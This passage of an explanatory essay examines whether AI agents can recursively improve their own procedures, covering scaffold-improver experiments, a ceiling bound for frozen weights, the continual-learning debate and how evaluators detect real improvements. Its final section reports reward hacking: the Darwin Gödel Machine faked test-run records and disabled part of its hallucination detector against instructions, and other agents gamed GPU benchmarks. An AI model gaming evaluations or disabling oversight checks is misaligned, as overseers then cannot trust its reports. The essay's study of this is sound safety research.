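| Where the improver learned its instructions | Banking customer service | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 games | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (first version) | 33.3 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 81.4 |
| Customer service | 47.1 | 64.3 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
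| ARC-AGI-2 | 44.8 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Customer service and command line | 46.0 | 58.0 | 66.9 | 82.5 |

Instructions learned from a single benchmark raised scores on the puzzles, games and customer service tasks but lowered them on command-line tasks. Command-line tasks need a lot of processor time, so practices learned elsewhere about how many tests to run at once may not have suited them. Learning from two kinds of task removed the loss. Kong and colleagues ran each search only once, so some of the smaller differences could change in a repeat.

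As with STOP three years earlier, an editable improver brought no benefit when the model running it was too weak. On the customer service task, the agent started at 33.3%. It scored 32.2% when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the improver and 51.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 did.

### Revising skills and the skill-editing process together

FreeEvolve learns its instructions in one campaign and uses them in another, while *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) improves its skills and its way of improving them during the same run. It divides the improver into five written procedures for diagnosing a failure, looking up related attempts, deciding how many new versions to try, proposing an edit, and carrying it out.

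The fast loop uses these five procedures to revise a task skill after a failure. The slow loop runs after every two rounds of the fast loop. It turns the recent history of successful and unsuccessful edits into a report that looks like a failed task, then applies the same procedures to that report to revise the procedures themselves. This needs no extra mechanism, because the procedures are in the same format as the task skills.

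The system chooses which version of a skill to develop further based on each version's score, how rarely it has been picked, and its meta-productivity, which is the average gain of its children over its own score. If a version scores 0.40 and its three children score 0.45, 0.38 and 0.43, its meta-productivity is (0.05 − 0.02 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.02. The system can therefore choose a mediocre version that keeps producing better ones, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine can.

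With one frozen model, Gemma-4 31B, test accuracy came out as follows.

| Version | OfficeQA (questions about documents) | SealQA (questions that need web search) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| A fixed skill written by people | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
| Fast loop only | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Both loops | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

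The slow loop's reported gains are 6.38, 8.05 and 1.92 points. Wang and colleagues attribute all of this to the improved procedures, but their fast-loop version could also try only one new version of a skill at a time and couldn't borrow ideas from other branches of the search. Some of the gain may therefore come from a wider search.

The scores also seem to vary a lot between runs. In a separate test, both loops ran for six rounds instead of five, with one more update to the improver, and accuracy on OfficeQA was 48.94%. That is 6.38 points below the main result and the same as the score of the fast loop alone. When the system ran for 24 rounds with the same number of updates to the improver, accuracy fell to 39.84%. The household percentages are consistent with a test set of 52 tasks, which would make the gain there a single task. The SealQA result is more encouraging, but the experiment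 as a whole is weak evidence that the improver got better.

*You Live More Than Once* (2026) supports the main result. It compares a system that revises its skill-writing procedure with one that keeps the procedure fixed. For most of the run, the revising system had the better skill library, with more helpful skills and fewer harmful ones.

### How far a fixed improver can get

These gains don't mean much unless we know what an unchanged improver would have achieved. An experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which Claude Code wrote skills for a two-armed robot, helps show this. Only the skills improve, although the researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. The model that writes the skills keeps the same weights, prompts and tools throughout, so it is a fixed improver in the sense used here.

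Even so, performance often rose steeply. In one campaign, the first draft of a skill succeeded on 56% of hidden table layouts, and after ten rounds of repair it succeeded on 95% of new ones. Such a rise doesn't by itself show that the system was getting better at improving itself.

Of the seven skills that passed the final exam, five were first drafts that needed no repair. Where repair was needed, it made a good result more dependable but did not clearly raise the best result available. In eight such campaigns, Bai and colleagues compared each repaired version with a new skill that the same model wrote from scratch. The repaired versions did better on average in all eight, by about 15 percentage points per round. But the rewrites varied widely, from 4 to 44 successes out of 45 within one campaign. When Bai and colleagues compared only the best version of each kind, the repaired version did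 better in five campaigns and the rewrite in three.

Another experiment, on stacking three bowls, separated two possible reasons for the advantage. In one condition, the model could revise the previous version and run some tests of its own, but it received no report on how that version had done in the official practice tests. The table gives average differences over three campaigns.

| Comparison | Extra successes out of 45 |
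|---|---|
| Repair with the report, against a rewrite from scratch | 10.2 |
| Revision without the report, against a rewrite from scratch | 8.7 |
| Repair with the report, against revision without it | 1.5 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with the previous version, and the detailed feedback added little. Three campaigns are too few for statistical significance, though each difference was in the same direction in all three. Saving a procedure and building on it is valuable in itself, as stated in the first premise, but it can produce a long run of improvements without changing the improver.

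Repetition also failed to solve the hardest problem. In nine campaigns on the three-bowl task, Claude's skills succeeded in 78% to 95% of exam attempts. But the exam allowed no safety stops, and every campaign's exam had at least three, usually because the robot pushed an object out of its workspace. In the last three campaigns, the model had much more practice data and could see these failures in its reports, but it only reduced them and never eliminated them. A better improver might have found a different strategy, but this experiment had no way to produce a better improver.

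### How much of the premise holds

Better procedures have made a better improver at least once, which is all the weak claim requires. The hyperagents' improver worked on a task that was new to it, without the task agent it had developed alongside. FreeEvolve's learned instructions beat the originals on new agents with the same budget. Both results come from bounded settings, with a fixed model, a fixed evaluator, and tasks that a program can score. The gains on agents that already worked ranged from a few points to about 14.

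The strong claim requires better procedures to keep producing a better improver, and the experiments rarely go past one step. In FreeEvolve, the copy that revised the instructions always followed the original version, so the experiment didn't test whether the improved instructions would have been better for producing the next set. MetaSkill-Evolve lets its improver revise itself, but the main run made only two such revisions. STOP ran for more rounds, but on a much narrower problem.

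To show that the improvement continues or accelerates, researchers would have to repeat the equal-budget comparison across a series of improvers, each produced by the one before. In the one long comparison so far, the hyperagents with a head start finished 0.03 ahead of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

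## Whether fixed weights set a ceiling

In most experiments on improvers, the base model's weights stayed frozen throughout. The third premise is that these fixed parts do not set a low ceiling on how far the system can improve. But a repair agent can only follow debugging methods that its model can interpret, and can only write down methods that its model can generate, so rewriting the scaffold may eventually stop helping.

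### An upper limit for frozen weights

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues turn this suspicion into a mathematical bound. They write a system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold. V(z) is the quality of a piece of work z, from 0 to 1. For the repair agent, it could be the share of a program's tests that pass. V\*(W) is the highest quality the system can reach with any scaffold the model can construct, so changing the scaffold alone can't take the system past V\*(W).

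The proof is short. Suppose that round t of revision raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ. The total gain can't be larger than the distance from the starting draft z₀ to the ceiling, so

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ V\*(W) − V(z₀)

however many rounds T there are. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero. If the repair agent starts at 0.40 and V\*(W) is 0.80, at most eight rounds can add 0.05 each. Conversely, a system that gained at least some fixed amount in every round would eventually pass any limit.

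Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked this algebra with a proof-checking program, but the program can't check the two assumptions that connect it to real agents. The first is that a new scaffold can extend what the agent can reach while the weights stay the same. Suppose a test fails at random, so the repair agent can't tell whether its patches work. If it writes a script that runs the test in isolation and keeps the script for later rounds, it can confirm patches it couldn't check before. The second assumption is that a ceiling V\*(W) exists. Together, the assumptions imply that progress with frozen weights must stop eventually but may come in jumps before then. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want safety auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

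The ceiling assumption is weak because a scale that ends at 1 always has a highest reachable value, even if that value is 1. The bound therefore matters only if V\*(W) is well below 1. With 1 in place of V\*(W), the same inequality also applies to systems that retrain their weights. For example, a repair agent that passes 98% of its tests can gain at most two percentage points, however it learns, and only harder tests could show whether its abilities are still growing.

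The bound also applies only to scaffolds that the model can build for itself. In SkillsBench, skills written by people raised agents' pass rates, while skills the agents wrote without experience lowered them. A person could therefore improve an agent that can no longer improve itself, without changing its weights.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that adding more agents doesn't raise the ceiling either. If several agents attempt a task and something picks the best answer, the result can't be better than the best answer any one of them could give. This is true of a single task but misleading for a collection of tasks. If one agent can fix only the first 50 of 100 bugs and another can fix only the last 50, picking the working patch each time fixes all 100. The proof doesn't account for this because it compares the agents' best results on any task, not their averages over all tasks. In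 practice the agents may have the same weaknesses. Among 30 agents built on two models from one company, most failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and at least one task was too hard for all 30.

### What the experiments measured

The 55 tasks were real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Each agent had four rounds to revise its work, and its scaffold stayed the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gain was 0.097 in the first round of revision, then 0.036 and 0.033. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, it was 0.156, then 0.068 and 0.029.

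The gains shrank as the theory predicts, but they could have shrunk without any ceiling. Solved tasks can't improve, so they add zeros to the average gain, and the remaining tasks are harder. The agents also stopped working on a task once it passed, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, commits changed less code as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools had the same pattern. Perhaps most programming, with or without AI, starts with large changes and ends with polishing.

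They acknowledge that the decisive experiment is missing. It would keep one model fixed and test it with four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools during a run and keep them. For each scaffold, it would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. Scaffolds extend what a frozen model can reach if richer ones solve tasks that simpler ones can't solve in the same number of attempts, but not if the share stays flat.

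Even this experiment wouldn't determine V\*(W), because if progress stopped with the fourth scaffold, a fifth might still do better. An experiment can only show that the ceiling is at least as high as the best result so far.

### A scaffold that trains a new model

A scaffold can hold any program, including one that trains neural networks. Suppose the repair agent collects records of its successful repairs, writes a training script and uses it to produce new weights W′. If it then runs on W′, its limit is V\*(W′), which may be higher. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that a scaffold with permission to change the weights "escapes the bound by construction". They give SEAL as an example and add that its forgetting may impose a different limit.

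A rule against changing W doesn't restore the bound. The agent could leave W unchanged, train a second model and call it as a tool. If the second model counts as new weights, the bound no longer applies to the system. If it counts as part of the scaffold, the bound still holds but rules out very little, because V\*(W) must be at least as high as the best result the agent could get from any model it can train.

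This reply is more practical than the equivalence argument, in which a frozen language model simulates a computer by producing one symbol after another. At a tenth of a second per step, simulating a program of a billion steps would take more than three years, while a training script runs at the computer's normal speed. But the agent has to be good enough at machine learning to write a useful script, and it needs data, processors and permission to use them. An agent that can only edit its skill library can't get past its ceiling this way.

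The reply also supports the strong claim less than it first seems to. An agent that passes its ceiling by training a model uses a procedure to start the improvement, but parameter learning supplies part of it. This makes procedure learning a step toward recursive self-improvement, as in the weak claim, but doesn't show that it is enough by itself.

### How high the ceiling might be

Even for an agent that does no training, the ceiling V\*(W) could be too high to matter. Every successful change to a scaffold, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine made, shows that the earlier scaffold was below the ceiling. In *SelfSearch* (2026), ten generations of changes to an agent raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 43.8% to 55.1% with GPT-5.6 models and from 65.2% to 73.0% with DeepSeek-V4 models. There can be room for improvement even when the first scaffold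 already works well, as when the DeepSeek agent improved from 81.7% to 86.7% on a set of 120 software issues.

Other results suggest that weights matter more than scaffolds. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, Haiku solved between 44% and 49% of the tasks and Sonnet between 85% and 89%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. Changing the feedback between rounds made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule one out. Feedback is only a minor part of a scaffold, so the experiment compared a large change in weights with a small change in procedure.

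How much a scaffold change helps also depends on the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which models designed their own improvement process. With a strong model, this worked better than human-designed pipelines, but with a medium model it worked worse.

### Training the weights after the scaffold stalls

If changes to an agent's scaffold stop helping and training then brings a large gain, the weights may have been limiting the agent. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the full record of each run and chose whether to rewrite the agent's scaffold or train an adapter for its weights, and which reinforcement learning algorithm to use for training. It could alternate between the two, but on all three tasks it started with the scaffold and turned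 to the weights when progress stalled.

The tasks were to identify the right criminal charge among 191 in Chinese law, write fast GPU code for a step in predicting protein structures, and fill in missing values in measurements of gene activity.

| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with weight training added | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
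| Processor code (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Gene activity (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Weight training helped on every task and made the processor code 12 times faster. But Hebbar and colleagues didn't test weight training alone, so the results can't show whether the scaffold changes were needed first. They also don't report giving the scaffold-only version extra rounds to match the computation used in training. On the legal task, training rewarded the model for writing programs that classified the test cases accurately. The 70.1% accuracy was measured on those same cases, so accuracy on new cases could be lower.

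The gene task shows that an agent can stall well below its ceiling. The scaffold-only version spent its rounds adjusting the settings of an existing method. After training, the model added two lines of code that round each value to a whole number and replace negative values with zero, since a cell can't contain a negative or fractional count of molecules. Hebbar and colleagues present this as knowledge that scaffold changes had not reached. But anyone could paste those two lines into the frozen agent's scaffold, and a model the size of gpt-oss-120b can certainly write them. Training made the agent more likely to find an idea that was already within its reach.

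The processor code is also a file that would run just as fast if the agent went back to its old weights. For tasks like these, the agent can save a successful result as a procedure, so better weights mainly help it find that result. That still matters a great deal, because an agent that needs a million attempts to find an idea will probably never find it.

The scaffold-only version also involved parameter learning. Its best scaffold for criminal charges trained a small text classifier, for which the benchmark supplied 5,332 example cases. The weights of gpt-oss-120b stayed frozen while a procedure in the scaffold trained new parameters, as in the reply about scaffolds that train models.

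### Alternating between workflows and weights

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, alternated the two kinds of learning for two full cycles. Their method, MASS, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the tasks, judge the results and improve the procedures. Each procedure is a workflow, a page of text that divides a research task among several copies of the model. It gives each copy a role and instructions, specifies what the copy must report back, and sets the order in which the copies work. One cycle has three stages:

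1. The model carries out a task with the current workflow, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the workflow. It repeats this for several rounds.
2. It does the task 18 times with the best workflow and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
3. A training program removes the workflow from the prompts in the best records and fine-tunes an adapter on those records.

The third stage is distillation. When the model had no workflow to follow, it handed part of its work to another copy in 1 of 110 runs before training and in 87 of 110 after two cycles. The trained model then fills all three roles in the next cycle's search for better workflows.

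| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (scientific research) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 29% | 32% |
| DSBench (data science) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 35.2% |

On the first four benchmarks, the score per output token rose to between 1.2 and 1.6 times its original level. Both higher scores and shorter outputs raise this ratio. On DSBench, the score itself rose by only 2%, so most of the ratio's increase came from shorter outputs. The slight drop on Terminal-Bench suggests that the training didn't help with every kind of work.

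Lee and colleagues also ran the original model with the trained model's workflows, which helps separate the effect of weights from that of procedures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results after one cycle, and the table leaves out ties.

| What differed | Comparison | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Only the workflows | Original model with the trained model's workflows, against the original model with its own | 64% |
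| Only the weights | Trained model against the original model, both with the trained model's workflows | 71% |
| Both | Trained model with its own workflows, against the original model with its own | 80% |

The 64% result is evidence that parameter learning improved the part of the system that learns procedures, because the trained model wrote workflows that helped even the original model. The 71% result shows that the original weights limited how well the model could carry out a given procedure. Eight of the 12 tasks in these comparisons had also supplied training data, so the effects may be smaller on new tasks.

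On 11 of the 12 tasks, however, the model with its original weights found at least one workflow within 20 rounds that won all six outside judgements. The search succeeded much sooner when GPT-5.5 wrote and judged the workflows. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weaker model could find good workflows but took longer.

Procedures also made the training more efficient. A model trained on records of several copies working together won 68.3% of its comparisons with the original, while one trained on records of a single agent won 64.0% despite using about 1.4 times as many training tokens. An agent that can learn both procedures and parameters may therefore improve faster than one limited to either, but neither MASS nor SIA tested this with equal computation for each kind of learning.

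### Can notes replace learning on the job?

SIA and MASS scored many attempts at each task, but an editor or an accountant can't do the same job 18 times and keep the records of the best attempts. They improve by noticing small mistakes as they work. An agent with frozen weights can only keep notes, skills and old conversations, and people disagree about how much it can improve that way.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known case against notes. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after a mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying to play. Patel argued that no student would learn this way, however good the notes became. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for podcast production and found that the models didn't improve with practice as human editors do. They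 picked up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended, and summaries helped only partly. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, would often undo an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

The example is weaker evidence against notes than it seems, because a language model isn't a beginner. A professional saxophonist who reads "play the second verse more softly" can do it at once. Notes work only when they direct an ability the reader already has. Patel's argument therefore amounts to claiming that V\*(W) is low for many jobs, because they require abilities that the weights don't contain and that nobody can put into words.

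In a reply, the newsletter Interconnects called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". It argued that models already adapt quickly to what is in their context, but people rarely give them all the relevant material from a job. Some models could already read everything Interconnects had published, an estimated 500,000 tokens, at once. The newsletter argued that with more context, better retrieval and stronger reasoning, the result would look the same as continual learning, and it expected this to feel like rapid adaptation by about 2027.

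In a reply below Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended training the weights. In Greenblatt's view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving on both counts. For Patel's podcast tasks, Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough.

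ContinualSkillBench gives each side some support. Agents did better when they kept past work and feedback in context, so a frozen model can improve with experience. But adding a skill library usually lowered their scores on open-ended questions, where good judgement is hardest to write down. The task sequences were much shorter than a human editor's first year of work.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Another essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, argues that continual learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume.

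Patel's forecasts have since changed more than the argument about notes has. In December 2025, Patel predicted in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that progress would be gradual, with human-level continual learning perhaps another 5 to 10 years away. In August 2026, Patel used the saxophone example again in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, and still didn't think AI could do whole jobs as well as people by writing files to pass from one session to the next.

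In November, Patel (2026) forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but changed this view partly after watching AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel maintained that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

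Others still disagree widely on timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Patel's two positions are compatible if AI research is easier to learn from checkable results than most office work is. A model might then become an excellent AI researcher while remaining a mediocre podcast editor. It wouldn't need to learn editing from notes, because its research could produce a successor that learns better. The first model's ceiling would then matter only until it had trained the second, and the improvement would no longer depend on fixed weights.

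## How a system can tell whether a change to itself is an improvement

The fourth premise is that the system can tell good changes from bad ones. It must do this for each successor it trains, each new debugging method, and each rewrite of the instruction for writing methods. An evaluator can err by keeping a change that doesn't help or by rejecting one that would have helped. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, since an evaluator that rejects everything never keeps a bad change.

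### Proving that a rewrite will pay

The strictest evaluator is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes a machine that starts with one program for doing its job, however badly, and another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment (including probabilities) and the utility function, which is the quantity the machine should maximise. It continues until it finds a rewrite for which it can prove

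expected utility if the machine switches to the rewrite > expected utility if it doesn't

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

Suppose the repair agent worked this way and had 10,000 jobs ahead of it. A rewrite takes an hour to install and saves one minute per job, or about 167 hours in total. The agent only has to prove whether installing the rewrite or continuing without it has the higher value, so it doesn't have to calculate either value exactly.

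Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem implies that the machine won't take the first small improvement it can prove if that means missing a bigger one. A machine that doesn't switch goes on searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes every better rewrite it might find later. If switching now is worth 100 and waiting for something better is worth 120, the inequality is false and the machine shouldn't be able to prove it. The same reasoning covers changes to the proof searcher, which must increase utility through all the later changes they affect. The machine will replace its utility function only if switching to the replacement scores higher under the present one.

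"Globally optimal" here means better than waiting, given the axioms and the search method, and not necessarily the best possible program. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, and a proof from wrong axioms could lead to a harmful rewrite.

Some real improvements have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those could be about useful rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much in such cases either. This reply is unconvincing, because people often adopt improvements without proof after trying them out.

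The bigger practical obstacle is writing the axioms. To prove that a new debugging instruction will help, the repair agent would need a mathematical description of the bugs it will meet and of how its language model will respond to the wording. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that seems certain to help a coding agent but may confuse it in a setting the tool wasn't designed for. Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to supply the right ones.

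In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no evaluator program that always returns a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the evaluator on itself, then fails its task if accepted and succeeds if rejected, so the verdict is wrong either way. An evaluator that accepts only changes proven to be improvements avoids bad changes but misses infinitely many good ones. These are worst-case results about all possible programs, so they don't show that ordinary agents can't improve. They also don't apply to an evaluator that consults a person.

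### What better theorem provers would change

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If AI can prove this, it might also seem able to prove that a change to its own code is an improvement.

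The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why its authors are certain of the result. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves this exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

The repair agent has no vetted statement to start from, because nobody has formally defined what makes a new debugging instruction an improvement. Such a definition would require axioms about future bugs and the language model, which are missing. Better theorem provers make proofs easier to find, but they don't supply these axioms. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms describe the world. This limit matters little for the Riemann hypothesis, which is purely about mathematics.

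Formal proofs could still help with some changes to a scaffold. Suppose the repair agent rewrites the code that searches its library to make searches faster. It could prove in Lean that the new code returns the same results as the old code for every input, then measure the speed. Such proofs should become easier to produce as AI gets better at mathematics. But a change that leaves every result the same can only save time or memory, and most of the changes discussed so far were meant to make the agent choose differently.

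A system can also use proof checking to score its tests. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code for proving theorems. Lean checks the proofs, so the agent can't get credit for a false one. But the evidence that a rewrite helped is still a test score, because a valid proof of one theorem doesn't show that the agent will solve more theorems in future.

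### Testing on tasks the agent hasn't practised

Most self-improving agents rely on tests, and a robot experiment from late 2026 shows how misleading a poor test can be. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, a frozen language model controlled a simulated arm that sorted and stacked objects, with a limit of 14 model calls per task. The system could change only two parts of the agent's instructions, a list of general rules and a list of facts about the robot and its tools. One round went like this:

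1. The agent attempted 24 training tasks.
2. A language model, the proposer, studied the failures and rewrote the rules and facts.
3. An automatic gate rejected rules that contained numbers or named particular tasks or objects. It also removed any fact whose numbers didn't come from the robot's own measurements.
4. The agent attempted 24 validation tasks three times with the old text and three times with the new.
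5. The new text replaced the old if it succeeded in at least 3 more of the 72 attempts and was no less safe. An attempt was unsafe if the arm or gripper touched the table.

The researchers then tested the results on an "evaluator" set and a "final" set, each with 33 tasks attempted three times. These tasks required sequences of skills that the agent had not practised, and the improvement procedure was not given the scores. The researchers compared this with a simpler version that kept every lesson it wrote, with no gate or validation.

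| Instructions | Evaluator set (successes out of 99) | Final set (successes out of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 42 | 33 |
| Description of the robot written by people | 48 | 43 |
| Every lesson kept, after four rounds | 24 | 23 |
| Gate and validation, first version (no change accepted) | 42 | Not tested |
| Gate and validation, second version, two runs | 84, 60 | 73, not tested |
| Gate and validation, third version, two runs | 79, 77 | 73, 71 |

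Keeping every lesson made the agent much worse, even though its success on training tasks was still rising in the third round, when its evaluator score halved. The lessons had begun to include the names of training tasks, as well as heights and angles from particular scenes. They also added checks that used up model calls.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of validation, because the simpler version also lacked other parts of the full procedure, such as a memory of earlier proposals and an instruction to save model calls. When the researchers removed only the validation check from the third version, the agent kept all four proposals and still scored 70 on the evaluator set. That was a single run, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from writing better proposals.

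Validation was also easy to pass by chance. The outcome of a task changed between two identical runs about 26% of the time, so a useless proposal had roughly a 28% chance of passing. If all four proposals in a run were useless, the chance of keeping at least one would be about 73%, which made the separate test sets essential.

The agent mostly learned from the improved text to fit more arm movements into each model call. The improved text's advantage shrank when the limit was raised from 14 calls to 20. At that limit, the agent succeeded 68 times on the evaluator set with the starting text and between 83 and 89 times with three improved versions. When a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, controlled the arm, one of the improved texts lowered its score from 21 to 13.

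In the tests on unpractised tasks, the gripper touched the table in seven attempts, all with improved instructions. The same part of one finger made contact each time. It sits 12 millimetres below the point whose position the robot's tools report, so the agent couldn't tell how close it was to the table. The agent also couldn't record the hazard as a fact, because the gate accepted only facts that the tools had measured. The researchers recommend that the software that moves the arm enforce a minimum clearance, whatever the agent has learned.

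The researchers also let the system rewrite the proposer's instructions, which takes far more resources to test because each version of the instructions has to produce several agents. Over three fresh runs each, agents produced with the new instructions succeeded in 229 of 297 evaluator attempts, compared with 166 for the old instructions. However, two of the three runs with the old instructions had rejected every proposal and kept the starting text. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The new instructions also led to two unsafe attempts, versus none for the old, so they failed a safety standard the researchers had set in advance.

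### How much evidence to require

Repeated testing gives useless changes many chances to get lucky. If an agent tests 40 of them and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is 87%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with statistical tests that become stricter as the agent makes more attempts. One version allows test number k a false-acceptance chance of

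5% / (k(k + 1))

This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow.

One experiment compared quick and stricter tests on a system that adjusted the settings of a numerical method. With quick tests of eight examples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the stricter tests, none of 2,000 runs did, but the tests required 8.9 times as many evaluations, and the final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%. A fixed 5% standard for every change also produced no false acceptances and used slightly fewer evaluations than the stricter tests. When the numerical method had to be more accurate, even the quick tests made no errors, so the extra evaluations brought no benefit.

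Strict standards also reject real improvements. In a separate calculation, a small, real gain had a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance of passing the tenth test under the stricter scheme. If later improvements are smaller, an agent will need much more evidence to recognise them.

More evidence doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a case in which every accepted change raises the score but makes the system worse. Suppose the repair agent can fix ten bugs, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each update makes one repair fast enough to count and breaks another completely.

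| Updates accepted | Repairs within the time limit | All repairs the agent can make |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent isn't cheating, and the evaluator counts fast repairs correctly. Moser and colleagues recommend using quick tests for each update and occasionally running one with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

### Scores that an agent can game

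An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement, much as one of EURISKO's heuristics took credit for others' discoveries. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold and tests the results. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that its language model sometimes wrote a false record of running tests and later treated that record as evidence that its code worked.

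The researchers tried to use self-improvement to stop the agent from inventing tool results. They scored new versions on how well they avoided this, with a maximum score of 2. One version reached 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another scored 2 after only two changes, but it had not solved the problem. Against the researchers' instructions, it had disabled part of what they used to detect invented results.

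An evaluator that used only scores would have ranked the cheating version first. Zhang and colleagues discovered the cheating because the system keeps a record of every version and every change to its code. They had also hidden the code that checked for invented results, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't hide it.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) notes that fixing one weakness in an evaluator often leads agents to game some other aspect of their work that nobody is monitoring. One response is to improve the evaluator along with the agent. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that can replace its evaluators, but only after checking each replacement against known correct results that don't depend on any evaluator. Without such a check, the agent and evaluator could converge on a wrong standard.

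Another defence is to select agents using data they never see. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, each agent sees one score while it works, but the outer loop chooses among agents by their results on hidden data. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The researchers then tested the agents on writing GPU code, which had played no part in the selection. They counted how often code that was faster in an isolated test failed to bring a matching gain in real use. This form of gaming fell from 55% of cases to 32% for the best agent, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The drop is encouraging, but gaming remained common, and the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites had reduced it.

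The best agent also changed part of its own evaluation. One scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent added a small patch that kept the rest of the evaluation running. The patch fixed a real fault, but an agent that can repair its scoring program may also be able to corrupt it. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, its data and its record of past tests where the agent can't change them.

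### Reading and undoing changes

When the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated, a person could find the cause by reading a short piece of changed code. If training had produced the same behaviour, the researchers would have had to look for the cause in a large set of altered weights. The main safety argument for procedure learning is that a reviewer can read a new procedure before the agent uses it, compare it with the old version, and restore the old version without losing everything else the agent has learned. For weights, this is possible only in special cases, such as removable adapters or the household agent's edit to a single block of weights.

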